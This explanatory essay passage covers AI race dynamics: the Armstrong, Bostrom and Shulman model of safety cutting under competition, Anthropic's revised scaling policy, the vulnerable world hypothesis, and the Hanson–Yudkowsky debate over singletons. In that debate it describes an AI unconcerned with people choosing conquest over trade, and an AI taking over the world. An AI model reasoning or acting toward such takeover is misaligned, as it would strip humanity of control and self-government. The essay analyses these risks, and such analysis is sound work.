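The philosopher Huemer (2020) gives a reason to expect such weapons to spread. A technology powerful enough to do great good can usually also do great harm. An airliner needs a lot of energy to cross an ocean, and on 11 September 2001 hijackers used that energy to attack buildings.

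As Sandberg acknowledged, inequality isn't the root of this problem. Someone willing to release a plague would be just as dangerous in a world of equals. But inequality can add to the number of people with a grievance, and it determines whether anyone is strong enough to repress everyone else. Killing many people is also difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed just over a dozen people. AI could supply some of the skill such groups lack, while better vaccines and detectors could help defenders. If defences improved faster than weapons, the leaders would have less reason to repress everyone else.

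### Less caution in a close race

A race can endanger everyone before anybody wins it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

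A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its margin over the second:

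winner's safety = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe by at least Δ. If the leader is as safe as the formula specifies, overtaking would gain the second team nothing, because the extra risk of disaster would cancel out the benefit of winning. If the leader were any safer, and therefore slower, the second team would have reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 90% when Δ is 0.1 and 50% when Δ is 0.5. With an enmity of 0.5, a Δ of 0.5 is enough for complete safety.

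The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster. A μ of 2 means the best possible team leads the worst by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
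| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows nothing chooses its precautions for an average race. Once it knows that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to cut them. Risk rises when teams know their own capability, and usually rises further when they also know their rivals'. The last row is an exception because skill matters little there and the teams are less hostile, so it is safer for a team to know how it compares with its rivals than to know only that its own capability is low.

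This result counts against Sandberg's hope that openness would keep a race stable. But the model doesn't let teams make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for agreements. Openness would reduce the danger if it also reduced enmity enough. Five fully informed teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than five ignorant teams with an enmity of 1, though with two teams the reverse is true.

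The model also shows how fear of a smaller harm can cause a larger one. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks life under a rival would be as bad as an AI disaster. If it is wrong, it risks everyone's future to avoid something people could have survived. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the model applies to any technology that gives the first team an outsized share of the benefits and lets teams speed up by taking fewer precautions. Molecular nanotechnology might qualify.

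### Spending a lead on safety

By this reasoning, a large lead can make everyone safer. A developer six months ahead could spend five months on testing and still finish first, while one a week ahead could not.

Anthropic made a similar connection in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this, since a careful developer that pauses while level with a reckless one may only let the reckless one win. But if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one could pause, and in a close race none would. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on Epoch AI's index in July.

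A lead helps safety only if the leader knows it is ahead and chooses to use the extra time for safety work. Developers keep their best systems private, so a leader may not know how far ahead it is. It may also prefer to use the time to extend its lead. This can't happen in the model, where every team fears a disaster and judges the danger correctly. In practice, an overconfident leader two years ahead could be more dangerous than a frightened one two months ahead.

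### When near-equality is dangerous

Equal power is also dangerous if one party's mistake can kill everyone. In the earlier example, ten governments each have a 10% chance of making a ruinous mistake. If one government's mistake damages only its own country, the other nine can help to repair it. If any one mistake would destroy the world, the chance of destruction is 65%, compared with 10% under a single government. So whether several independent powers are safer than one depends on how far the damage spreads.

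Bostrom developed this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anybody could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials, a few murderous people in each country could have destroyed its cities.

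Bostrom thought that worldwide surveillance and global governance would protect against many black balls. According to a policy summary quoted in The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, the surveillance would in some cases have to be in place before the invention. The obvious objection is that any tyrant who took over such a system would already be able to watch everybody. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising Bostrom's proposal, replies that Bostrom discussed these drawbacks himself. He held that the strength of the case for building such a system depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true.

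Caplan thought that people who turned to world government to prevent catastrophes might bring on a worse one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not leave for another country. One reader commenting on Econlib's extracts from Caplan answered that under a world government, a would-be despot would at least lack the foreign enemy he needs as an excuse for seizing power. Another doubted that a constitution would restrain officials whose subjects had nowhere else to go.

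### The dispute over singletons

Yudkowsky feared a future without a singleton. In the chapter "Singletons Rule OK", he imagined many independent powers, each able to attack the others, wasting much of the universe's resources on defence and on racing to claim more. Hanson had called such racing "burning the cosmic commons". In such a future, nobody could stop a sadist with enough computing power from torturing vast numbers of conscious digital minds. Yudkowsky argued that any world that successfully bans slavery must be able to limit what people do with their computers.

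Hanson replied that planning to build an AI that would take over the world sounded like declaring total war. Yudkowsky said that he had no wish to fight anybody and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket. He was concerned with the values of whoever gained the option of ruling. He said that an AI with no concern for people would choose conquest if it valued conquest at 1,000 units and trade at 10.

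Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to. Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, and said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he came to share his assumptions. He objected to the war that creating one might require. Yudkowsky would have accepted a constitution under majority control if no AI could improve fast enough to take over.

A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, could be a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone enforced. He suggested that people who formed one before anybody had a decisive lead might divide the benefits more fairly than a winner would. Countries could also cooperate without forming a singleton. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes treaties under which each side's military and police AI would obey the agreed terms, provided that engineers learned to read an AI's goals well enough for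 the other side to verify them. Such a treaty could prevent an arms race while leaving independent governments in place to correct each other's mistakes, but the same technique could also make a bad treaty very hard to escape.

### Who gets hurt

In the table below, a small lead is one that rivals can soon close. A large lead lets its holder overpower weaker parties but not its main rivals, and a decisive lead would let its holder dominate everyone. A restrained winner leaves others alone, an exploitative winner uses its advantage against them, and a mistaken winner causes harm unintentionally.

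| Lead | Restrained winner | Exploitative winner | Mistaken winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Rival firms that lose sales | Customers, workers and weaker firms, until they find an alternative | Mostly the winner and those who rely on it, but all of humanity if the race led it to release something that spreads worldwide |
| **Large** | Firms and states that lose income and influence | Weak states and their populations, and possibly all of humanity if a rival starts a major war to stop the winner | Many populations, though strong rivals can help them recover unless the damage is worldwide |
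| **Decisive** | Nobody at first, but everyone is in subjection and depends on the winner's successors | Everyone outside the ruling group, and humanity's whole future if the rule is permanent | All of humanity, including the winner, if nobody can reverse the mistake |
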